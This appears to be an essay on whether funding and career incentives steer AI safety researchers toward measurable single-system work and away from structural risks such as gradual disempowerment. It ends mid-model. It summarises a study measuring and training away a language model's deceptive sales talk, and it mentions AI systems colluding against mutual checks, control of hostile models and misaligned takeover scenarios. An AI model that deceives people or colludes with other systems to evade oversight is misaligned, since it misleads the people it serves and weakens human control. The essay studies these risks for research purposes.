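# Do incentives pull AI safety researchers toward legible single-system problems?

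## Single-system problems, structural problems and what makes a problem legible

AI safety research tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Its researchers work at AI companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes. Many of them say that a catastrophe could come from diffuse causes, such as developers racing each other, a small group gaining too much power, or large numbers of AI systems interacting in unplanned ways. Yet much of the field's technical work examines one model at a time, to find out whether it lies or how easily an attacker can break it. One suspicion is that funders, publication venues, benchmarks and employers reward work on clearly defined problems, and that researchers choose their problems accordingly.

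### Two projects

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a language model from deceiving a potential house buyer. They used conversations between two language models. One plays the seller, who knows the true features of the house and has to persuade the buyer to view it. The other plays a trusting buyer. A separate model reports what the buyer believes about each feature as the conversation goes on.

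The measure of success, called belief misalignment, is how much further the buyer's beliefs are from the truth at the end of the conversation than at the start, divided by the number of things the seller said. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness, and belief misalignment tracked their ratings more closely (a correlation of 0.79) than any of four older measures. The team used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards replies that earn a better score. They trained a small Llama model on about 9,700 dialogue pairs and held back 2,400 for testing.

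The work ends with a score on those 2,400. The standard instruction-following version of the model scored 0.49 and the trained one 0.11, which is 77.6% lower. The trained seller also scored lower on its selling task, 0.40 against 0.53 for the standard version, though the paper does not count this loss as significant. In a newer experiment, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training for honesty had a much smaller effect, reducing one model's deception rate from 21% to 17–18%. The two papers use different tasks and measures, so the results do not contradict each other. A researcher could start to investigate why they differ by running one paper's method on the other paper's test.

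A researcher who wants to know how people keep political influence once states no longer need their labour has mostly history for data. Douglas (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, suggests studying the fall of the British aristocracy, company rule in India, the Meiji Restoration in Japan, and Norway, which has oil wealth without the politics that often come with it. The method is comparison and argument, with some formal modelling if the researcher can find a model that fits. *Tearing at the Seams?*, a paper on automation and the decline of democracy, is a finished example of such work. It reviews the competing explanations of why modern democracies arose, then examines how advanced AI would affect each cause.

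There is no agreed measure of success. Douglas lists as open questions which features of the world would indicate that people are losing influence, how to approximate them, and how to allow for important things that are hard to measure. The end goal is even less clear, because a researcher would need to work back from a picture of a good and feasible future, and finding one is roughly Douglas's own main focus. Douglas still expects that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the listed projects in 10 to 20 hours, but the student would lack a way to tell how much that progress had helped answer the larger question.

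### Accidents, misuse and structure

The house-selling experiment addresses a *single-system problem*, a safety problem that researchers can pose and study in one AI model or agent. The conversation involves two models, but the researchers train only the seller and use the buyer for measurement.

A *multi-agent problem* is a safety problem that arises from interactions between AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives examples such as collusion between systems that are supposed to check one another and failures that affect many systems at once. Aligning each system, or getting it to act as its designers or users intend, may not prevent such problems. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues more generally that a system built entirely from compliant parts can still behave unsafely as a whole because of how the parts influence each other.

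A *structural problem* is a risk that arises from interactions among many actors, institutions and AI systems, and that can remain even if each system works as intended. The term owes much to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step of a causal chain. With an avalanche, they write, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. To test whether a risk is structural, they imagine one agent behaving differently and ask whether the danger would stay much the same.

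Their historical example is the European railway network before 1914. On one prominent (and disputed) reading, even though the trains worked perfectly, their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped bring on a war that few of them wanted. An AI counterpart would be software that lets one nuclear power locate another's missiles and submarines. In a crisis, each side would then feel pressure to strike first, even if no AI took part in the fighting. This risk is structural but not multi-agent in the sense above, because it doesn't require AI systems to interact.

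The categories overlap in practice, because an accident can have partly structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

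Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe also co-wrote, gives a stricter definition of structural risk. It divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A harm is structural if it arises from interactions among multiple agents, including people and organisations, and if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. The paper excludes structural risks from its scope because each often needs its own approach, and because the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. It adds that much of the technical work it describes would still help, for instance by giving regulators models that can be aligned to whatever standard the law sets.

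Little of this will be new to safety engineers outside AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the lessons of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering for software-controlled systems, beginning with her claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe's example is software that predicts crime. Developers can remove a measured bias from the model, but changing the model alone cannot break the feedback loop between policing and data. If police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next version.

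### Gradual disempowerment

Among the structural problems covered here, safety researchers discuss *gradual disempowerment* in the most detail. In this scenario, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) sets out the argument at length, and the machine-learning conference ICML published a version titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

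1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people control them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because those systems cannot run without people.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, including labour, decision-making, art and companionship.
3. Decision-makers come under pressure to use the substitute. Those who hold out lose their place to those who do not.
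4. As participation falls, the reasons to look after people weaken. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less cause to educate its citizens or to listen to them, and less need of them as soldiers, police and officials.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to resist. Voters might try to protect their economic position through the state, but the companies that gain from automation can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion.
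6. The loss of influence may become permanent, and because human flourishing takes a lot of resources, it could end in extinction.

This can happen without any AI system plotting, even if every system does what its owner asks. The paper therefore argues that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not enough.

Much of the argument depends on the first step's claim that states treat people well because they need them. The evidence offered includes rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work, and which tend to be less accountable to those citizens. Norway doesn't fit this pattern well. It was a democracy long before it found oil and remained one, so perhaps institutions that are already strong can outlast the dependence that helped create them. Douglas, a co-author of the original paper, collects other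 objections, including that people could keep pace by owning shares in the AI economy, that aligned AI could help solve the problem, and that property rights will hold. Douglas expects that property rights will not hold by default, and criticizes existing models for tending to assume them rather than examine them. The question remains unsettled, and it is hard to say what observation in the next few years would settle it.

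### One or many, sharp or diffuse

Whether a problem is single-system or structural is separate from whether it is well defined or vague, and real research questions fall into all four combinations.

| | Sharply specified | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **One system** | Does training against belief misalignment make a model's sales talk less misleading in conversations it has not seen? | What should a model be aligned to, when people's values conflict and change? |
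| **Many systems or actors** | Do organisations of AI agents reach their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned? | How do citizens keep influence over states that no longer need their labour? |

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) raises the question of what to align a model to, and gives an example of why it is hard to answer. Imagine that an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system was arguably aligned. If transformers later did severe harm, someone judging by consequences would have to call the same system misaligned. The question has no clear answer here even though the example involves only one system.

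The question about organisations of agents, by contrast, involves many systems but is sharp, because researchers can build such organisations and test them. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues that did so and found that the answer can be yes. Douglas proposes similar work, using simulations of hundreds of agents to see how far ideas spread among them. So a reward for sharpness alone would not push researchers towards single systems in particular, because it would also favour work on simulated populations and discourage open-ended questions about a single model.

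Diffuse problems can also be made sharp, usually by leaving out part of the original problem. Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires an intention to deceive. Belief misalignment avoids the dispute by ignoring intention and measuring only how far the buyer's final beliefs are from the truth. Suppose a house has five features and a buyer starts undecided on all of them, at 0.5 each, for a total distance from the truth of 2.5. A seller who tells the truth about three features and lies about two leaves a fully trusting buyer at a distance of 2, which the formula scores as better than saying nothing. Every workable measure has cases like this, but the problem it defines, which has a clear finishing point, is narrower than the problem of honesty. An index of human influence would narrow the problem of gradual disempowerment in a similar way, and Douglas already worries about people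 gaming it.

### Legible to whom

A problem is *legible* when an outside evaluator, such as a funder, a reviewer or a manager, can easily understand it and judge whether work on it is making progress. Some problems are easy to understand, but progress on them is hard to judge. Most people quickly understand the worry that governments might stop listening to citizens they do not need, yet two experts could read the same essay on it and disagree about whether it made progress. The worry is also harder to understand than it first seems. One commenter on Douglas's post, who often thinks about risks from misaligned AI, reported being unable to keep in mind a coherent version of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims.

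Legibility also depends on the evaluator. A political scientist could probably grade a comparison of oil states with more confidence than a machine-learning reviewer could, but might not be able to judge a reinforcement-learning result. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for social scientists and historians to join the people working on AI policy, and noted that these scholars, especially those outside economics, had been slow to take an interest. Some of the apparent vagueness of structural problems may be due to who reviews the work.

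The programmer and essayist Wei Dai uses the word for a different audience. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or understandable, so that they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while the problem looks unsolved. These people decide whether to release a system, whereas a funder or reviewer decides whether to back a project. Dai argues from this definition that work on highly legible problems may do little good or even cause harm. Dai also suspects that problems illegible to leaders are more likely to be illegible to researchers and funders. That is plausible, but the post contains no data for it, and it is easy to imagine exceptions. For example, a minister can readily see why mass unemployment matters, but a grant committee has no common test for comparing two proposals about it.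 Dai's list of neglected problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes the concentration of resources and power after AI becomes as generally capable as humans, which is a structural problem by any of the definitions above.

Evaluators are the audience that matters for the dispute about incentives, because they award grants, publications and jobs. The dispute is about what explains *the gap*, which is the difference between the weight researchers give to structural scenarios and the share of their effort they spend on those scenarios. The *incentive explanation* is that researchers would choose different projects if money, jobs, publication and status were awarded differently. The *judgement explanation* is that researchers choose single-system work because they think it does the most good. The *selection explanation* is that the field admits and keeps people who were already trained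 for single-system work or drawn to it. A machine-learning graduate who thinks deceptive models are the most urgent danger, and who has a grant to study them, fits all three explanations.

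## What researchers say is likely and what they work on

Surveys measure how much weight researchers give to structural scenarios. A few people have estimated how much effort goes to these scenarios by counting staff and papers, often by hand. Both figures depend heavily on how one defines "structural", and under some definitions the gap between weight and effort disappears.

### Forecasts in 2020

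In August 2020, three researchers sent a survey to 135 people in AI safety and governance, most of them at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 replied. The researchers asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that ended humanity or permanently ruined its prospects, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

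- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to take over the world. The label for this scenario was "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. This is the first part of "What failure looks like", an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.
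- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. This is the second part of Christiano's essay.
- Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- Someone misuses AI on purpose.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. "Other" had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the alternatives respondents described had no public write-up. The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three scenarios that involve misaligned AI (the hostile superintelligence and both parts of Christiano's essay).

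Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Their confidence in these estimates was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random. The survey team also noted that "Superintelligence" had by then received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, though respondents thought it about as likely as the rest.

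On a strict reading that counts only war, structural scenarios had about a sixth of the total weight. War is the clearest structural case because the AI involved may work exactly as its makers intended. This share is based on means because medians cannot be added up, and the mean for each of the five scenarios was between 15% and 18%.

The figure doubles to about a third if the scenario of easy-to-measure goals also counts as structural, and there is a reasonable case that it does. In Christiano's description, a police force uses AI to reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, companies use it to raise measured profit, and people gradually lose the ability to steer the result, without any coup. Correcting one of these systems would not prevent the outcome, so the scenario passes the test in Google DeepMind's safety plan. But each system optimises for the wrong target, an alignment failure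 that an engineer can study in one model. By the definition used here, a structural problem can remain even if each system works as intended, and it is unclear whether a system that maximises reported profit, as its owner asked, is working as intended.

The comparison depends a good deal on where the easy-to-measure goals scenario is counted. If it counts as structural, the remaining misaligned-AI scenarios (the hostile superintelligence and the influence-seeking systems) also come to about a third, so the two sides are about equal.

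### Newer surveys

A much larger exercise ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own.

Three risks tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; and competitive dynamics, meaning that developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems. Power centralisation followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. They gave 16.6% for competitive dynamics, 18.0% for power centralisation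 and about 17% for misalignment, meaning AI systems with the wrong goals. They therefore judged racing and concentrated power about as likely to cause a catastrophe as misalignment.

A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, a far lower threshold than in 2020. The 24 figures are also separate probabilities for overlapping risks, so they can't be converted into shares of a whole and compared with shares of effort.

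The panel included policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists as well as AI safety researchers, and some members had put themselves forward. Experts rated the severity only of risks within their own expertise, so most of those who rated competitive dynamics had chosen to study it. A separate question avoided this problem by letting every expert pick their three greatest concerns from the full list of risks. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

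Saeri and colleagues asked how the chance of catastrophe would change if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. With those efforts, the estimated chance fell by 10 percentage points to 7% for competitive dynamics, and by about 7 points to 11% for power centralisation. They did not ask about *tractability*, the progress expected from an additional unit of work on a problem, and they caution that a large fall may only reflect a high starting point. They also say that the remedies for power centralisation and similar risks lie in competition policy, labour protections and governance, which are outside the reach of developers' safety teams. An expert could therefore rank power centralisation near the top and still see no reason for a machine-learning researcher to change projects.

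Asking researchers where resources should go is therefore more informative than asking them what is dangerous. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports how 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in the field, answered a question about resources in February 2026. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, and "AGI" here means AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.) Forty-three respondents wanted the community to direct more effort to the risk of AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the 59 respondents favored very slightly less effort on takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). Nearly all of that lean came from people who expected AGI after 2032.

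Respondents could also name up to three sub-fields that should get significantly more resources. Only 15% named technical safety research, which put it tenth of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations made up the top tier.

These answers suggest that many leading people think the current allocation is wrong at the margin. However, AI-enabled human takeover is only partly a structural problem. A president who uses obedient AI systems to seize power is misusing them. The structural part is the conditions that make the coup possible, such as an army that no longer needs soldiers who might refuse orders.

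Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the comments that the attendees had been selected for a shared outlook and had received memos arguing for this priority. Kulveit guessed that they represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk. An organiser replied that attendees' own votes had moved many of those memos up the reading list, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. Kulveit also found the question ambiguous, since some people may have voted to expand everything while others divided a fixed sum. The criticism deserves some weight because Kulveit works on structural risk and had little reason to play down a result that favoured it. The 43 votes are good evidence of what one influential circle thinks, but much weaker evidence of the field's views.

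### Counting people and papers

The most detailed overview of technical work is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. It sorts papers and posts from the year ending November 2025 into about 70 research agendas and roughly estimates the number of full-time staff for most of them.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: adjusting a model by optimising its output | more than 500 |
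| Safeguards: filters and monitors around a model in use | more than 100 |
| Finding concepts such as deception in a model's internal states | 50–100 |
| Control: getting useful work from a model that may be hostile | 5–50 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 10–15 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 10 |
| Aligning AI to a social contract | 5–10 |
| Deciding whose values AI should follow | 5–15 |
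| Aligning AI to human practices and institutions | 5 |

The last five rows make up a section called "Multi-agent first", with 35 to 55 people in total. Only the agendas on multiple AIs, with 20 to 25 people, are mainly about how AI systems interact. Iterative alignment and safeguards employ more than ten times as many people as the whole section.

That ratio is inflated because the figure of 500 covers the teams at AI companies that turn a raw model into a product, and much of their work would continue even if nobody worried about catastrophe. But the contrast remains without those teams. The agenda on finding concepts inside models is about as large as everything under "Multi-agent first", and it is one of several agendas in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

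A more serious problem with using the review to measure the gap is that Arb Research left out policy, strategy and "indirect risk". It concedes that it mostly captured legible work on legible problems, which it describes as things one can already write a paper about. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the team searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, followed about 120 safety researchers, and read the field's main forums. These methods would probably miss a political scientist writing on automation and democracy. The "Multi-agent first" section was new in 2025, and it is hard to tell how much that reflects new work rather than a new way of classifying old work.

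An agenda's name can also mislead readers about the purpose of its papers. One paper listed under interpretability has the subtitle *A Strategy Against Gradual Disempowerment*. Another, on language models that become misaligned when they compete for audiences, is listed under both multi-agent theory and an agenda about how narrow training corrupts a single model.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts staff by organisation and finds 604 full-time staff in technical safety and about 500 in non-technical work, including policy and advocacy. The technical count includes 11 people in the multi-agent category, of whom eight work with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and three work at the company Softmax. Another two people, at Formation Research, study how a bad situation could become locked in. Together, these 13 people make up about 2% of the technical total.

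The headcount is what the post calls an intuitive guess, made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Each organisation gets one label, so all 30 people listed for Google DeepMind count as miscellaneous. Some of the company's researchers write about multi-agent problems, so the true multi-agent share must be higher than 2%. The total may be wrong too. One commenter compared the new figures for past years with the same writer's earlier ones and suspected that the current count was also too low, by 50–100%. The headcount for the entire technical field is barely larger than Arb's estimate for iterative alignment alone, which shows how much the total depends on whether company product teams are counted.

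*Whose Safety?* (2026), one of two newer counts of papers, classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability accounted for 34.9%, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for 19.3% and alignment training for 18.2%. Together, these three areas, which mostly examine one model at a time, made up 72% of the papers. Almost 94% of the papers relied on automated metrics, about 1% studied people, and 0.8% drew on systems in use. The sample comes from machine-learning and language-processing venues plus three AI ethics venues, so its coverage is limited in the same way as that of Arb's search.

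*Brainrot* (2026) found more than 2,000 safety papers at the leading AI conferences in 2025 alone, about 12% of everything published there. The largest group concerned information hazards, a term that usually covers models leaking private or dangerous information. *Brainrot* found nearly as many safety papers in one year as the other count found in six, so the two must define safety very differently. Even so, structural topics are not the largest group in either count.

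### How large the gap is

Changing the definition affects the share of effort far more than the share of probability. The headcount's tables allow three versions of the calculation.

| Who counts as working on structural or multi-agent problems | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the multi-agent and lock-in groups, out of all technical staff | 13 of 604 | 2% |
| These groups and the non-technical organisations labelled "research", out of technical staff and those organisations | 174 of 765 | 23% |
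| These groups and all non-technical staff, out of the whole field | 502 of 1,093 | 46% |

On the broad reading, structural scenarios had a third of the probability in 2020, about 30 percentage points more than the share of effort in the first row. On the strict reading, they had a sixth, and the share of effort in the last row exceeds that by almost 30 points.

Counting all governance work as structural overstates how much work is structural. A law that makes developers test each model for dangerous capabilities addresses a hazard in a single system, while an agreement between states to stop racing addresses a structural problem. Both are governance, and the headcount does not separate them. Its non-technical list also includes 50 regulators at the European AI Office and 20 people at the campaign group PauseAI. In a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a member of the Leverhulme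 Centre for the Future of Intelligence wrote that perhaps a quarter of that centre's 25 listed staff did work relevant to governing transformative AI. The middle row leaves out regulators and campaigners, but it also wrongly leaves out the 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is labelled "governance" even though it does a lot of research.

Anyone who reclassifies Christiano's scenario about easy-to-measure goals as structural should also reclassify the related research. Some researchers study how people can supervise a model whose work they cannot easily check, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. This work bears directly on the danger that AI will give people what they can measure instead of what they want. Moving the scenario but leaving this research on the single-system side makes the gap between what researchers say is likely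 and what they work on look larger than it is.

After these corrections, a gap remains within technical research. Even if the headcount missed two out of every three people who work on multi-agent problems and lock-in, they would make up only about 6% of technical staff, compared with at least a sixth of the probability. That leaves a gap of ten percentage points or more, if technical researchers hold roughly the same views as the mixed group of technical and governance researchers who answered in 2020. Their views may differ, since people who expect an AI-driven war have an obvious reason to go into governance, and the published results do not separate the two groups. The claim that the safety field as a whole ignores structural problems has much less support, since nearly half of the people in the headcount do non-technical work.

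### Why effort need not follow probability

Researchers could choose well and still work on scenarios they consider less likely. Suppose a researcher puts a misaligned takeover at 10% and a structural catastrophe at 20%, and a hundred more people could cut the first risk by a tenth or the second by a fiftieth. Working on takeover would reduce the risk by one percentage point, and working on the structural problem would reduce it by 0.4 points, so they should work on takeover even though it is less likely. The judgement explanation depends mainly on whether the real numbers look like this.

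In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 respondents rated technical research areas for importance and tractability, and research on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked highly. This counts against the explanation that few researchers work on multi-agent problems because the problems are unimportant or hopeless. The evidence is thin, however. Only three to nine people rated each of the top-ranked areas, and people qualified for the survey mainly by having written a key paper in one of the areas under review, so many respondents had a stake in the result. The survey also deliberately excluded governance and sociotechnical work, so it doesn't cover problems like gradual disempowerment.

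The wording also favours problems on which progress is easy to measure. An area counted as tractable if 10 million dollars over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements", so an area where progress is real but hard to measure would score badly.

Forecasts and effort also affect each other. Researchers who predict how a catastrophe will happen presumably account for the work they expect others to do. If hundreds of people are trying to prevent a misaligned takeover and seem likely to succeed, a larger share of the remaining danger lies elsewhere. When survey respondents attribute a large share of the risk to structural problems, that could be a sign that single-system work is succeeding. It would still be a reason for the next researcher to work on a structural problem, which is roughly what the summit attendees recommended.

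People outside the field also do some of the relevant work. Economists study automation and lawyers study monopoly without calling it AI safety. Another commenter on the headcount pointed to a very large social-science literature on AI governance that the count omits. A safety researcher who knows this may reasonably stay with problems that few people outside the field can work on.

### The same people's views and projects

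The incentive explanation is about individuals, so totals for a whole field can't test it. Suppose 25 of a field's 75 researchers work on structural problems. If all 75 give structural scenarios a third of the probability, the field's average estimate matches the share of researchers doing structural work. The two also match if 25 interpretability researchers are certain that catastrophe will be structural and the other 50, including the 25 who do structural work, are certain it won't be. In that second case, 50 people are working on something other than what they fear.

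None of the surveys and counts above links individual researchers' forecasts to their own projects. The February 2026 survey comes closer than most because it compares respondents' timelines with their preferences about what the community should fund. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover. But these preferences don't show what respondents choose to work on themselves.

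*Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research non-profit FAR AI published in 2024, reports interviews with 17 safety experts about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and which research direction would reduce the risk most. Seven accepted some version of the misaligned takeover story and two explicitly rejected it. Others stressed instability, extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or a collapse of institutions. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, was the most popular research direction, with six supporters and two opponents. Governance research and tests of a model's outward behaviour had four supporters each. The write-up does not show whether those who feared structural collapse chose different research from those who feared takeover, but it names many of the interviewees, so a reader can follow some of them individually.

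Gillian Hadfield's views and work fit together well. Hadfield feared a structural failure in which AI agents that don't follow social and legal rules destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on. Hadfield was running sharply specified experiments on whether groups of learning agents can pick up such rules. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanently concentrated wealth and power at about 5%. Belrose's remedy was to spread open-source AI, which is more policy and engineering than safety research.

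The match is less clear for Alex Turner, who rejected the usual takeover story and expected a complicated mixture of job losses, shifts in wealth and a gradual loss of human control. Arb Research lists Turner at Google DeepMind in 2025, as first author of work on steering the company's Gemini model. David Krueger called the world's failure to solve coordination problems the fundamental issue, and wanted research that would show policymakers why AI needs governing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists Krueger's group of 15 under reinforcement-learning safety, though that may reflect the labels more than the group's work.

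Turner's case looks like an example of the gap within one person, but it does not favour any of the three explanations. A researcher who expects a structural catastrophe may still judge that steering models is the most useful thing they know how to do. They may also have taken a job at a company that needs its models steered. Holly Elmore, an interviewee who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suggested an explanation closer to selection. Elmore thought people in AI safety unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical, and persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was the work they already enjoyed.

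*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which combined interviews with a survey of AI safety and ethics researchers, comes closest to a systematic measurement. Participants reported which kinds of research they did and which they would value doing, and the difference was their gap score. They also rated risk scenarios, which governance researchers considered more imminent than technical researchers did.

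In the study, the only significant difference between the kinds of research people did and the kinds they wanted to do was that they wanted to do more field studies and fewer laboratory studies. If incentives were pushing large numbers of researchers away from the work they value, one might expect more differences. But the scores concern methods, such as qualitative work or laboratory experiments, and someone can be happy doing experiments while wishing they were about another problem. The preference for field studies is also relevant because these studies look at AI where people and institutions use it, and many structural questions need that kind of evidence.

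## How rewarding measurable work shifts effort

Suppose a researcher thinks single-system and structural work are equally valuable, but funders can check only the single-system results. Economists usually analyse such cases with the model in Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of the paper's main examples, teachers paid according to pupils' scores on a test of basic skills may drill those skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test doesn't cover. Opponents of this kind of pay wanted a fixed wage instead, and the model gives conditions under which they are right.

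### The multitask model

An employer (the "principal") wants a worker (the "agent") to do two tasks, but can measure only one of them.

- t₁ is the agent's effort on the measurable task, and t₂ is the effort on the other one.
- B(t₁, t₂) is the benefit to the principal.
- C(t₁, t₂) is the personal cost of the effort to the agent.
- x = t₁ + ε is measured performance, where ε is random error with variance σ².
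- αx + β is the agent's pay. β is a fixed wage, and α is the reward per unit of measured performance.
- r is the agent's dislike of risk, which matters because pay based on a noisy measure is uncertain.

The agent chooses the efforts that maximise αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂). The principal, who can predict this choice, picks the α that maximises B − C − ½rα²σ², the joint surplus after subtracting the cost of risk. If the agent ends up doing some of both tasks, the best reward is

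α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Subscripts mark derivatives, so B₁ is the benefit of slightly more effort on the measurable task. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that one more unit of measured work displaces. Suppose an extra hour of measured work is worth 3 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, which is worth 4 an hour. The top of the fraction is then 3 − 2 = 1. If that half hour were worth more than 3, the best reward would be negative. If the tasks make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the principal should reward the measurable task more strongly.

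Holmström and Milgrom consider a case where the agent's cost depends only on total effort, so an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. They assume that people like working up to a point, say 40 hours a week, and that the principal gets nothing if the agent puts no time into the unmeasured task. On a fixed wage, the agent works 40 hours and has no preference about how to divide them, so the principal can ask for the best mix. With any positive α, only measured hours earn extra pay, so the agent moves every hour to the measured task and the principal gets nothing. The best α is therefore zero, even if the measure is perfectly accurate and the agent doesn't mind risk.

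Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), described two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. The principal can pay for it using whatever poor measure exists, or weaken the reward for the measurable work that competes with it for time. A funder who wants more structural research could therefore offer prizes for it, or pay researchers' salaries for several years without asking for benchmark results.

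Another option is to divide the work between people. In Holmström and Milgrom's model of job design, one worker gets the easily measured tasks and strong rewards, while the other gets the remaining tasks and weak rewards. They caution that the model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. The model also leaves out tasks that make each other easier, so it may not suit research in which one kind of work contributes to the other.

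The model predicts a shift towards measurable work of any kind, including sharply specified multi-agent experiments.

### How research differs from piecework

Holmström and Milgrom think their model best fits piece rates, commissions, and pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. But research careers last decades, and a researcher's main reward for a good paper is usually a better chance of getting the next job or grant. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) model such rewards, with workers trying to influence how productive the market expects them to be in the future. According to Holmström, career rewards distort effort in much the same way as bonuses, because some kinds of performance are more visible than others.

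Vague goals can weaken career rewards further. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (1999) applies a multitask model to government officials and finds that their incentives weaken when an agency has several missions, especially if outsiders are unsure which ones it is pursuing. Someone working on an open-ended structural question may have a similar problem.

Long careers can also help structural work. A researcher with a secure post can wait ten years to see whether an idea works, whereas the agent in Holmström and Milgrom's model chooses only once how to divide effort. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models work over time, with an investor who cannot see what an entrepreneur is working on. The investor pays a bonus for success, which both can observe. Such a bonus would be hard to copy for work on gradual disempowerment, since nobody has agreed on what success would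 look like.

Intrinsic motivation is a bigger difficulty for the model. Holmström and Milgrom allow their agent to enjoy working but not to care which task the work goes to, whereas scientists often do care. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists received and found that firms that let their scientists publish offered 25% less on average. This result depends on comparing offers to the same person, because better scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom.

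The discount may reflect career concerns as well as love of science, since publications help people get their next job. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found both motives. Those who valued publishing mainly for their careers would give it up for a smaller pay rise than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge, and some would give it up for nothing. If AI safety researchers vary as much, the same grant programme could redirect some and barely affect others.

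The model also has only one principal, who knows what the work is worth. An AI safety researcher may depend on a foundation, conference reviewers and an employer at the same time. If the foundation stops asking for measurable results, the reviewers may still want them. None of the three knows how valuable structural research is, and much of the disagreement in the field is about that value.

### Two researchers who make the same choice

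A simpler model can include researchers who care about their subject. A researcher spends a share e of their time on structural work and the rest, 1 − e, on single-system work, and chooses e to maximise

A√e + B√(1 − e).

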